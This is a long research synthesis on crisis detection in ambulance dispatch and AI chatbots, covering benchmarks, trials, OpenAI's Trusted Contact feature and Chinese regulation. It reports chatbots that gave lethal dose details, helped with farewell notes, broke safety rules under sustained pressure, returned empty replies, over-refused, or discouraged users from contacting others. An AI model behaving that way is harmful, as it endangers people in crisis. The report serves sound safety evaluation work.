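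Reducing undertriage usually increases overtriage. In 2023, Quebec raised the priority of 102 call types and lowered it for 24. Undertriage fell from 5.5% to 4.7%, while overtriage rose from 75.1% to 77.7%. Ambulance services tolerate this many false alarms because missing a dying patient is much worse than making an unnecessary journey. But unnecessary journeys leave fewer ambulances for the next patient, and driving with lights and sirens raises the risk of accidents. Nicoletta and colleagues found no agreement among researchers on what rate of either error is acceptable.

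### The Copenhagen trial

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping, and each minute without chest compressions and a defibrillator lowers the chance of survival. Dispatchers can start treatment by telling the caller how to do compressions, but first they have to recognise the arrest. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* cites studies in which dispatchers recognised between 46% and 98% of arrests during the call.

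Researchers in Copenhagen built software to help dispatchers detect cardiac arrests. It transcribed each call and calculated the probability of an arrest every second. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) summarises a test of the software on 108,607 recorded calls. The software detected 84.1% of arrests, compared with 72.5% for dispatchers. Its median detection time was 44 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for dispatchers.

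Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then tested whether this advantage would help dispatchers on live calls. From September 2018 to December 2019, the software processed 169,049 calls. When the probability passed a threshold, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. In half of these cases, a conspicuous warning appeared on the main screen. In the other half, the system only recorded the time of the alert. Dispatchers could ignore the warning, but those who accepted it were to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle at once.

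The trial randomised 5,242 calls. The researchers then used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to remove false alarms, and also excluded repeat calls and cases in which someone had already begun resuscitation. This left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 min | 1.70 min |
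| Average time to the software's alert | 1.39 min | 1.33 min |
| Calls with instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

Seeing the alert made almost no difference to how quickly dispatchers recognised the arrest. Those who could see it recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who could not. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant (for recognition, P = .15).

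#### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, but they do not report how often anyone followed one. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the cardiac arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen.

Dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts. Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were true arrests, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. The trial displayed about five alerts a day across the whole centre, and about one of those was real, so an individual dispatcher had little chance to learn when to trust them. The system also gave no reason for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. A dispatcher who was already asking whether the patient was breathing would have learned only that the software had also flagged a possible arrest.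 Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have given dispatchers more training.

The trial's design also left little room for the alerts to improve recognition. It included only calls that the software had flagged, and these seem to have been the easier ones, since dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without help, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. Even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 percentage points, yet the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 10. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit in these calls, but a modest benefit remains possible and could save lives in a large city.

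Some later accounts overstate the result. Puticiu and colleagues write that the trial "further validated" real-time support and quote the 93.1% and 90.5% figures without mentioning that chance could explain the difference.

#### What full compliance would have gained and cost

If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests: 22 missed with the alert on screen and 32 missed without it. In the group that saw alerts, they would also have recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner.

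The software raised 4,283 false alerts among the randomised calls. Most would have changed nothing, because the dispatcher had already sent a full emergency response for another reason. The remaining 1,519 would have led dispatchers to send extra ambulances, a rise of 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised.

This trade-off may be worthwhile, but the trial doesn't establish that. Recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee survival, and 28 journeys matter more when fewer ambulances are free. The estimate also assumes that dispatchers would stay equally alert to arrests the software missed. If they learned to wait for the warning, some of the gain would disappear.

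### A newer trial in Sweden

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18. Eleven developed models and tested them on past data, but none of the eleven used independent data from elsewhere. Only two were randomised trials, the one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden. Tests on past data can make a model look more useful than it is, as happened with the Copenhagen software, because they measure how well the model detects emergencies but not whether anyone will act on its output.

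*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the Swedish trial, which covered moments when at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. Software estimated each patient's risk from the nurse's notes and the answers to standard questions. In half the cases, it marked the highest-risk patient on the dispatcher's screen. The researchers checked whether the ambulance had gone first to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst.

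The success rate was 68.3% in 660 cases with the software's help and 62.5% in 585 cases without it (P = .047). Random choice would have achieved 55.7%. Dispatchers chose the patient the software selected 80.9% of the time when the screen marked that patient and 54% of the time when the selection was hidden, so the display clearly influenced them. Following the software every time would have raised the success rate to 72.2%.

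The improvement is uncertain. Spangler and colleagues ended the trial early to include it in a doctoral thesis, and they report that whether the result is statistically significant can depend on the random seed used to fill in missing data. Dispatchers knew which group each case was in, and some may have restarted the comparison when the software showed them nothing. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

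The evidence that dispatchers followed the advice is stronger, and it differs from the Copenhagen result. One likely reason is that the dispatchers faced different decisions. The Swedish dispatcher already had to choose a patient for an available ambulance, so following the software's suggestion required no extra resources. In Copenhagen, accepting an alert meant committing an ambulance and a physician, usually for a false alarm. A crisis reviewer might similarly let software pick the next conversation to read but hesitate when it recommends contacting somebody's family.

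The Swedish advice also seems to have made decisions faster. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation.

Telling people how confident the software is may not help them much. In the Swedish trial, the screen showed high confidence in red and low confidence in orange. The high-confidence recommendations were right more often (78.5% against 67.4%), yet dispatchers followed them at nearly the same rate (81.7% against 80.3%). Together, the two trials suggest that software can influence people without their learning when to trust it. But the Swedish trial covered only patients who could wait, and no randomised trial has yet shown that alerts help dispatchers with life-threatening calls.

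### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

The Copenhagen researchers could use Denmark's registry to check which patients had really had a cardiac arrest, but no comparable outcome confirms suicidal intent. If Daniel is alive in the morning, the neighbour may have saved him, he may have changed his mind anyway, or he may never have meant to act. A company can count how often its reviewers agree with the software, but it cannot calculate how many more real crises they would have caught by following its alerts.

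The right response is also less certain for a suicidal person than for a cardiac arrest, which always calls for compressions, a defibrillator and an ambulance. A suicidal person may need a conversation, a friend or a hospital, and the wrong choice can make things worse. Sending an ambulance to someone who has only fainted wastes a journey, but sending police or an ambulance crew to someone who was drafting a story may frighten him, reveal a private conversation to his family, and discourage him from confiding in anyone again. There is no estimate of this kind of harm comparable to the Copenhagen figure of 28 extra ambulances per arrest.

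The dispatch studies do not measure unwanted visits either. Nicoletta and colleagues excluded 30,971 calls that were cancelled or ended with the patient refusing transport, which would include many unwanted visits. NHS England treats mental health calls differently. It wants mental health specialists in control rooms, partly to avoid unnecessary dispatches, and vehicles that carry both a paramedic and a mental health professional.

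An ignored alert can also do more damage at a chatbot company. Every caller in Copenhagen spoke to a trained nurse or paramedic whether or not the alert appeared, and these staff recognised most cardiac arrests without it. If a reviewer dismisses a correct alert about a chatbot user, no one else may know about the danger. For the same reason, a company could not ethically copy the trial by hiding half of its alerts. It could instead send every flagged conversation to a reviewer and randomise only whether the reviewer sees extra information, such as a risk score or the sentence that triggered the alert. Comparing the reviewers' decisions and speed would show whether that information changes what they do.

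The comparison is closest when a user describes a physical emergency. Someone who writes that he has taken an overdose, or that his father has collapsed and isn't breathing, needs the same help as a person who calls an ambulance. Quebec's dispatchers treated 99% of overdose calls as urgent, although paramedics later judged only about three in ten of those patients to be urgent cases. A dispatcher can send an ambulance while still asking questions, but a chatbot company may not know the user's address. The fastest way to get an ambulance sent may therefore be to persuade the user to call for one.

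## How well chatbots respond to a crisis before any person arrives

A chatbot can try to persuade a user to call for help in its next reply, without waiting in a queue for a reviewer or knowing the user's address. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test by the data company Scale AI, found that one leading model took a median of 16.8 seconds to answer a person in distress. At that speed, Daniel would have had a reply before 23:43, about 21 minutes before a reviewer opened his case.

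In that reply, the chatbot could withhold information that would make an attempt more lethal, ask Daniel directly whether he intends to kill himself tonight, and encourage him to put any pills or weapons out of reach. It could also show him a crisis line's number or offer to bring in a person. Withholding information works whatever he does next, but the other steps depend on his cooperation.

### What DistressBench measured

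Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. In 299 of them the user sends one message, and in nearly all the others three. The user's messages are fixed, and each of 25 models writes all the replies. Every conversation has its own checklist, which a language model drafted and a clinician then heavily rewrote. Each item $i$ has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 20. Three language models judge whether the chatbot's final reply meets the item, and the majority decides ($\ell_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not). The score is

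$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A sample checklist gives 12 points for acknowledging the user's pain and 18 for naming the 988 Lifeline. If those were the only items, a reply that acknowledged the pain but didn't name the Lifeline would score 40%.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Example replies written by the clinicians scored 98.7%, though the clinicians could see the checklist. The table breaks the scores down by type of item.

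| Checklist items | Median model | Best model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Avoids moralising | 98% | 99% |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 95% | 97% |
| Shows compassion | 85% | 97% |
| Recognises the distress | 83% | 93% |
| Gives usable resources | 70% | 87% |
| Offers steps that reduce distress | 46% | 75% |
| States that it is not a clinician | 8% | 85% |

Most models are therefore much better at avoiding harm than at helping someone through the next ten minutes. Their average score was barely higher when the user was already acting (71.9%) than when the user was thinking about harm (70.5%).

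High scores partly reflect long replies. Muse Spark's median reply ran to 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and a statistical correction for length moved it from first place to seventh. The correction may be too harsh, because a safety plan needs some length. But 747 words take about three minutes to read, and a person in crisis may stop before reaching the phone number. The scores also match clinicians' overall judgement only loosely. Replies that clinicians would have sent met 67% of the items on average, compared with 58% for replies they would not have sent.

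#### Missing a resource is different from giving no referral

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one resource item, often a particular service or safety step. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing item. The chatbot had suggested some route to human help in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. The 5.5% with no route to human help correspond to about 2% of all fully recognised crises.

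A more common problem, found in 18% of the sample, was that the final reply left out the route. Often the chatbot had given a number earlier but didn't repeat it. The scoring counts this as a failure, although the number would still be there a few messages up. The omission matters less if someone in distress would scroll back to find it.

Conversations with several messages scored 68.5%, compared with 74.2% for single messages. The longer conversations may have been harder or had more demanding checklists, so the gap does not show that chatbots get worse as a conversation goes on. The researchers tried to settle this by having clinicians rate each reply separately, but withdrew the analysis because the clinicians agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict.

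#### Replies that never came

A chatbot may also fail to reply. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a content filter, and its successor Fable 5.1 did so in 1.7%. Fable 5's final message was empty in 34% of conversations with escalating distress but in under 1% of those about suicide plans, from which Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter reacts to agitation rather than danger. That conclusion is complicated by their finding that, across all topics, the filter blanked 17.8% of conversations in which the user was planning harm and only 2.4% of those in which the user was thinking about it. The researchers tested the model through a developers' service, and the consumer app may not have the same filter. Any company can easily check for this fault, and a fixed message with a crisis number would be better than an empty one.

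### Dangerous replies and unhelpful ones

A chatbot can score low for telling a desperate person what dose would be lethal or for offering a platitude, and *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to distinguish these failures. Its 2,046 messages came from 12 public collections of counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic chats. A language model sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking) or no crisis. Five chatbots answered each message three times, and a language model rated the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

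| Model | Mean score | Harmful, all messages | Harmful, self-harm messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.94 | 0.3% | 1.2% or less |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.92 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.75 | 2.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.72 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 0.5% | 2.9% |

Grok 4 Fast had a better mean score than GPT-4o mini, yet it was six times as likely to give a harmful answer to a message about self-harm. GPT-4o mini came last mainly because it repeatedly apologised that it could not provide the help the user needed and suggested a professional. Such replies are unhelpful and might discourage someone from asking for help again, but they don't give anyone a method of self-harm. The mean scores also make every model look better at handling crises than it is, because 60% of the messages involved no crisis.

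The dangerous answers mostly followed indirect questions. When asked what dose of an over-the-counter medicine would be fatal, Llama 4 Scout listed amounts for several drugs and put a poison hotline at the end. Grok 4 Fast often opened with a brief warning and then gave detailed instructions. A less dramatic failure was giving American helpline numbers to researchers outside the United States, which delays users who may need help immediately.

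These results have limits. Each chatbot saw a single message without any surrounding conversation, so nothing showed whether a question about doses came from a nurse or from someone considering an overdose. GPT-4o mini rated the responses and was also one of the models tested, though it ranked its own responses last. Its ratings were within one point of the human raters' 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two human raters. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

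Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that in more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most still helped too readily with farewell notes or suicide-related fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent, and expressions of concern increasingly appeared in the same reply as the harmful material. To be safe, a reply has to leave out that material as well as offer a phone number.

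### Danger that builds over a conversation

Daniel talked about his job for an hour before he mentioned suicide. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which scores models out of 10 on how well they detect a crisis, includes a similar case. A simulated user is anxious after losing a job and, in the eighth message, brings up sleeping pills and resignation. At that message GPT-4o, from 2024, fell to 6.4, while the newer GPT-5 mini held at 8.6. In another scenario, the user shows suicidal thoughts from the start. GPT-5 mini scored 8.6 on the first message, but GPT-4o caught up only around the ninth or tenth, when the crisis was completely explicit. If a user takes a minute or two over each message, GPT-4o's slower detection adds ten to twenty minutes of response latency before any queue begins.

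The problem may remain despite the improvement between those models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role plays by the company mpathic, each 10 to 15 turns long. The chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

The chatbot's replies can also get worse over a long conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) sorts 810 simulated conversations by how the chatbot's concerning behaviour developed. In some there was almost none, while in others it appeared early and persisted, built up gradually, or rose and then fell. A test of a single message and reply would miss the gradual kind. Scale AI's testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small model and got it to break a safety rule in 18. They were trying to provoke it, so the figure is weak evidence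 of what happens with ordinary users, but it shows that a model can pass short tests and still break safety rules under sustained pressure.

A monitor that keeps track of earlier turns could catch some of this. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* checked 6,237 chatbot replies in 705 conversations and found that after one risky reply, the next was more likely than usual to be risky in the same way. Several detections in a row are therefore stronger evidence than one, but weaker than the same number of independent detections, because a detector that misreads a user's dark humour once will probably misread it again.

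### Detectors that run while the chatbot writes

An in-line safeguard can use a separate classifier to check each message, and these classifiers are now fast enough to do so. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested classifiers on posts rather than chats. The most accurate was a single small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a clinical instruction. It took 0.56 seconds per post and cost about a dollar per thousand posts. A pipeline of several cooperating models judged severity less well and took about five seconds, nine times as long, but even that would finish before many replies are complete. Cost may be a bigger obstacle than speed, since a company would pay about a million dollars to check a billion messages with the single model.

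Judging severity is harder. A general content-moderation tool labelled 69 of 123 posts about suicidal behaviour, and 21 of 54 about suicidal thoughts, as suicide attempts. If it ordered a review queue, it would put some people with suicidal thoughts at the front alongside people who had just taken an overdose. The small model's mistakes tended to be off by one severity level. Every method did poorly on posts that expressed only suicidal thoughts, partly because passive wishes to be dead are ambiguous.

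*Beyond Simulations* provides the best evidence from real use. It audited conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot that runs alongside an independent classifier for suicide risk and self-harm. The researchers, most of whom work for Ash's developer, had another language model search 20,000 conversations from late 2025 for cases. That model flagged 800, of which the classifier had caught 456. Clinicians checked the rest and confirmed 80 real cases that the classifier had missed.

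The classifier's sensitivity was therefore at most 456 out of 536, or 85%. It may have been lower, because clinicians did not check whether all 456 were real and the language model may have missed some cases too. But in 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot had already given crisis resources in its own reply. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. Together, the classifier and the chatbot's replies missed far fewer cases than the classifier did alone, which is possible only if they tend to fail on different messages.

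One user had given the chatbot a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, with red meaning "about to do it". The classifier did not flag later messages that contained only the symbols. Simulated tests are unlikely to include such a code. A classifier that reads one message at a time can't decipher it, but a chatbot that still has the user's explanation in its context may be able to.

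The audit's random sample of 600 conversations contained only six crises. Ash gave resources in all six, but the true failure rate among crises could still be over 40%. Ash's users chose a mental health product, so they may speak more openly about suicide than someone who opened a general chatbot for an unrelated task.

### What happens when the user declines

Current chatbots almost always refer users in crisis to outside help, which takes no staff time. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. In 99.7% of them, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply, nearly always by naming a specific resource, and in 73% it also asked about the user's safety.

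The scripted user then declined the help with lines like "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. Later the user changed the subject to medieval history, to test whether the chatbot would return to the referral. The table shows results for five of the chatbots.

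| Chatbot | Urged outside help after a refusal | Asked about safety after a refusal | Advised distance from means after a refusal | Returned to the referral after the change of subject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.6% | 5% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 97% | 65% | 83% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43% | 98% | 66% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19% | 84% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3% | 100% | 29% | 76% |

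(The first three columns are shares of replies, and the last is a share of conversations.)

Persistence in repeating a referral is a poor measure of care on its own. Gemini kept repeating the referral but seldom asked whether the user was safe, while Claude stopped repeating it but asked about safety every time. In all five product lines with two versions, the newer version stopped repeating the referral sooner, which could be a decline in safety or a deliberate attempt to avoid nagging. Chatbots that stopped sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. Someone who feels supported may stay in the conversation and stay alive, but may also see less reason to contact a person.

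When users refused outside help, only 2% of the chatbot replies that urged it asked what stood in the way. Nepal and colleagues point out that suicide prevention courses teach laypeople to ask this, because someone afraid of the police needs a different answer from someone with no phone credit. The chatbots persisted for only about one more refusal when a user stated an intention to die today than when a user expressed a passive wish to be dead.

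The argument against automatic referral is that it can make a person stop confiding. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, among them users and mental health professionals, found that people experience a refusal as part of the whole conversation, including what they expected beforehand and how the chatbot offers other resources. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for an hour may feel shut out when it gives them a hotline number. The scripted tests can't show how often people stop talking after a referral, because the simulated user kept talking whatever the chatbot wrote. The tests also left out the instructions and safety layers that companies may add to their apps.

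### Whether people follow a referral

Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching the web about suicide go on to call. Chatbot users may be even less inclined to call. In the survey by Ajmani and Ghosh, helplines ranked fairly low among the resources people would turn to in a crisis.

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, asked 202 adults with recent mental health concerns what had happened after they used AI for emotional support. The chatbot had at some point suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of them, and participants approved of this more than of anything else it did. But the survey did not detect that these suggestions made them more likely to contact a professional. Participants whose chatbot suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds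 of contacting a trusted person.

This is weak evidence that crisis referrals don't work. Nearly everyone had received one, so there were few people to compare them with, and the result is compatible with anything from a one-third drop in the odds to almost a doubling. Chatbots may also refer the most distressed users most often, and those users may be the least able to act. The result for friends has the opposite problem, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has mentioned having one.

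Participants in the same survey ranked six possible replies to a suicidal disclosure. The favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources. Participants were divided on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. Varadarajan and colleagues then compared how participants ranked resources and handoffs against replies that continued the conversation. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour resources and handoffs, people without suicidal thoughts in the past year scored +1.30 and those with at least two signs of high risk scored +0.07. The second group was the least inclined to want escalation, as the researchers say, but its near-zero score means that it favoured neither kind of reply.

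Continuing the conversation also has risks. Among the 107 participants to whom staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges mattered most, 61% said AI often or almost always helped them do so. But two-thirds of participants with active suicidal thoughts reported that a chatbot had normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief, compared with 44% of those without such thoughts. A survey can't show whether the chatbots made these people worse or whether people who were already worse had different conversations.

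The most common reason for choosing AI over a person, which 62% gave, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. Giving someone a crisis line number doesn't address that worry. Daniel shares it, and after he declines the number, a chatbot could ask what makes it hard to call and offer to help him write two lines to his sister. She might not have read his text any sooner than the company's, but he could also have called her himself at 23:45, before the company's detector had scanned his message.

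## What AI companies promise and what laws require

Not everyone in a crisis will call a relative or a crisis line, and some companies now promise to contact someone on the user's behalf. OpenAI began offering its Trusted Contact feature to adult ChatGPT users in May 2026 and aims to review each case in under an hour. The usefulness of that target depends on which parts of response latency it includes.

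### What the one-hour target covers

Trusted Contact works only after the chosen contact accepts the invitation. Someone who enrols during a crisis may have no protection that night, because the contact may not open the invitation until morning.

Once the feature is active, an alert passes through six stages.

| Stage | What OpenAI promises | Does the target cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the conversation | No stated time | Unclear |
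| ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact | A warning before the review | No |
| Trained staff review the case | Under one hour, as an aim | Yes |
| OpenAI sends an email, text or app notification | No stated time | Unclear |
| The contact notices the message | Nothing | No |
| The contact reaches the user | Nothing | No |

The promise, "we strive to review these safety notifications in under one hour", doesn't specify when the hour begins. If it begins when the software flags a conversation, the time lost while a detector misses earlier messages doesn't count. Suppose Daniel's company had taken a full hour for the queue and the review, and every other stage had lasted as long as before. The neighbour would have reached him at 01:26, 104 minutes after his message, and the company would still have met such a target.

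OpenAI gives no figures for how long its reviews take, so outsiders cannot tell whether most finish in five minutes or fifty-five, or how many miss the target.

The warning to the user needs no reviewer, so it can appear at once. It may prompt users to write to their contact themselves, but it may also frighten those who don't want to be found out. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI does not explain whether doing so stops an alert already under review.

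The message to the contact leaves out the chat, so Daniel's sister would learn that he had mentioned self-harm in a worrying way, but not that he had written "tonight". This protects his privacy but makes it harder for her to judge whether to ring him in the morning or wake a neighbour now.

Trusted Contact, which is for adults, extends an older feature that alerts parents when a linked teenager's account shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI states the one-hour aim when describing the adult feature, so the delays Common Sense Media measured on its test accounts remain the better guide for parents.

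Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm relies on training Claude to respond with care, detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or an intent to self-harm, and connecting them with crisis services. Anthropic has gone further for threats to other people, as the arrest in Florida showed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) made a similar distinction. The company would consider telling the police about an imminent threat to others, but it did not refer self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. Trusted Contact alerts someone outside the conversation to the danger, but not the police.

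### Three cases that slow review does not explain

Help can fail to arrive even when reviewers are fast. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how ill she was. Months later, the friend found the conversations, nearly 1,800 pages of them, on Rottenberg's laptop.

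ChatGPT had recommended the 988 Lifeline to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to someone trained to assess the risk and arrange care. Rottenberg had no way to get that connection unless she took the first step herself. Trusted Contact arrived 15 months after her death, and it might not have helped her, because she would have had to nominate one of the people she was hiding her condition from.

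The second case is a lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*. *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study of American policy on AI companions, names it as one of two prominent cases in the controversy over the deaths of young users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued in court that ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

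If the allegation is correct, detection worked but the company did not act on the flags. A larger review team could have helped only if the company had also sent it the flags. Both sides' accounts can be true, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times while no one reads the flags.

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. The company has said it considered alerting the police at the time but decided the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Because this review happened about eight months before the attack, the failure, if there was one, was in the threshold for acting on it.

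The outcome alone doesn't settle whether OpenAI set that threshold too high. A lower one would have led OpenAI to report this account to the police, along with others whose owners would never have hurt anyone, and OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts it had banned. No one can be sure that a police visit in June would have prevented a shooting in February. But "imminent" is a poor standard for a danger that takes months to develop, because a company that waits until the danger is imminent loses most of the time available to intervene.

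The clearest example of an alert that came too late is still a test, in which the alert reached Common Sense Media three days after the first disclosure. Late reviews aren't necessarily rare, because families and journalists can find a chat log, but only the company can see how long a flag sat in a queue.

### How many reviewers ChatGPT would need

OpenAI's published estimate, from autumn 2025, is that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR applied this to 900 million users and got about 1.35 million people a week. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share has not changed, that makes

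$$1.2\ \text{billion} \times 0.0015 = 1.8\ \text{million people a week}.$$

This is about three times the number of calls and texts that 988 received in all of September 2025, though 988 serves one country and ChatGPT serves most of the world.

One six-minute review per person would take 180,000 hours a week. About 1,070 reviewers would have to be reading at any moment, day and night. If each reviewer reads for 30 hours a week and spends the rest of the work week on breaks, training and notes, the company needs 6,000 reviewers. False alarms increase the number needed. The table uses the positive predictive values from the example of Cerebral's detector and assumes that the software misses no one.

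| Flagged cases that are real | Reviews per week | People reading at any moment | Reviewers employed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1.8 million | 1,070 | 6,000 |
| 66% | 2.7 million | 1,620 | 9,100 |
| 15% | 12 million | 7,140 | 40,000 |

These numbers are minimums because they are based on a steady flow of cases and reviewers who can read every language, and they exclude threats to others, domestic violence and medical emergencies. But they may overstate the work, because some of the 1.8 million people show only ambiguous signs that a reviewer could dismiss in a minute.

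OpenAI describes its review team as small, which is possible because the feature is optional. If 1% of users enrolled and were as likely as everyone else to show these signs, there would be 18,000 cases a week, or 107 an hour. With 11 reviewers on duty, the Erlang C formula gives a mean wait of 19 minutes before anyone opens a case, and with 12 the wait falls to 3 minutes. At that scale, a company could comfortably beat the one-hour target by adding one reviewer per shift, though false alarms would again add cases.

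Trusted Contact is affordable because only 1% of users would have a contact, but that leaves reviewers with no one to alert for the other 99%.

### China's final rules dropped the human takeover

China has come closest to requiring a person to join the conversation. In December 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), published draft rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Article 11 of the draft required a person to take over the conversation if a user explicitly raised carrying out suicide or self-harm. The company also had to contact a guardian or emergency contact promptly.

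China's final rules on AI companion services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, dropped the draft's requirement for human takeover, though accounts of the rules still conflict. SESEC, a European standardisation project in China, lists takeover among the requirements, but its summary describes the draft. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) covers the final measures and mentions only intervention and prompt contact. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, has no takeover requirement in Article 13, which replaced the draft's Article 11, or in the list of things a company must cover in its safety assessment.

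| | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user explicitly raises carrying out suicide or self-harm | The user clearly shows a state that threatens life or health, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss |
| Response in the conversation | A person takes over | The company provides help and takes other necessary measures to intervene |
| Response outside it | Prompt contact with a guardian or emergency contact | The same |
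| Who must supply a contact at registration | Minors and older people | All users |
| Time limit in minutes | None | None |

The final measures still allow a takeover, but the word "intervene" is broad enough to include an automatic message too. Article 9 requires staff in proportion to the size of the service, but Article 13 doesn't require any of them to read a conversation before the company contacts the family. A company could comply by letting software send every alert, in which case false alarms would go directly to families.

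Article 13 sets a strict duty to make contact, without the qualification "when necessary". *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Han Kun, includes that qualification when it describes the duty. Article 13 also requires companies to protect users' privacy while they identify risks, but it makes no explicit exception for a user who is afraid of her emergency contact.

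钟 (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, reports that the companion apps EVE and MoMood already ask adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact's mobile number when they register. This reaches far more people than an optional setting could. But the measures don't include OpenAI's requirement that the contact agree in advance, so many contacts may first learn of their role when they receive an alert. A user who objects can also enter a number that nobody answers.

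#### How soon is "promptly"?

The drafters required companies to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, but they set no time limit for "promptly". Technical standards could set one. In 法治日报's *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (2026), the legal scholar Ma Yufei asks how standards can turn duties such as helping a user in an extreme situation into requirements that inspectors can test. So far, the only mandatory national standard for these services covers the labelling of AI-generated content. The others are voluntary, and courts usually treat them as a guide to reasonable care.

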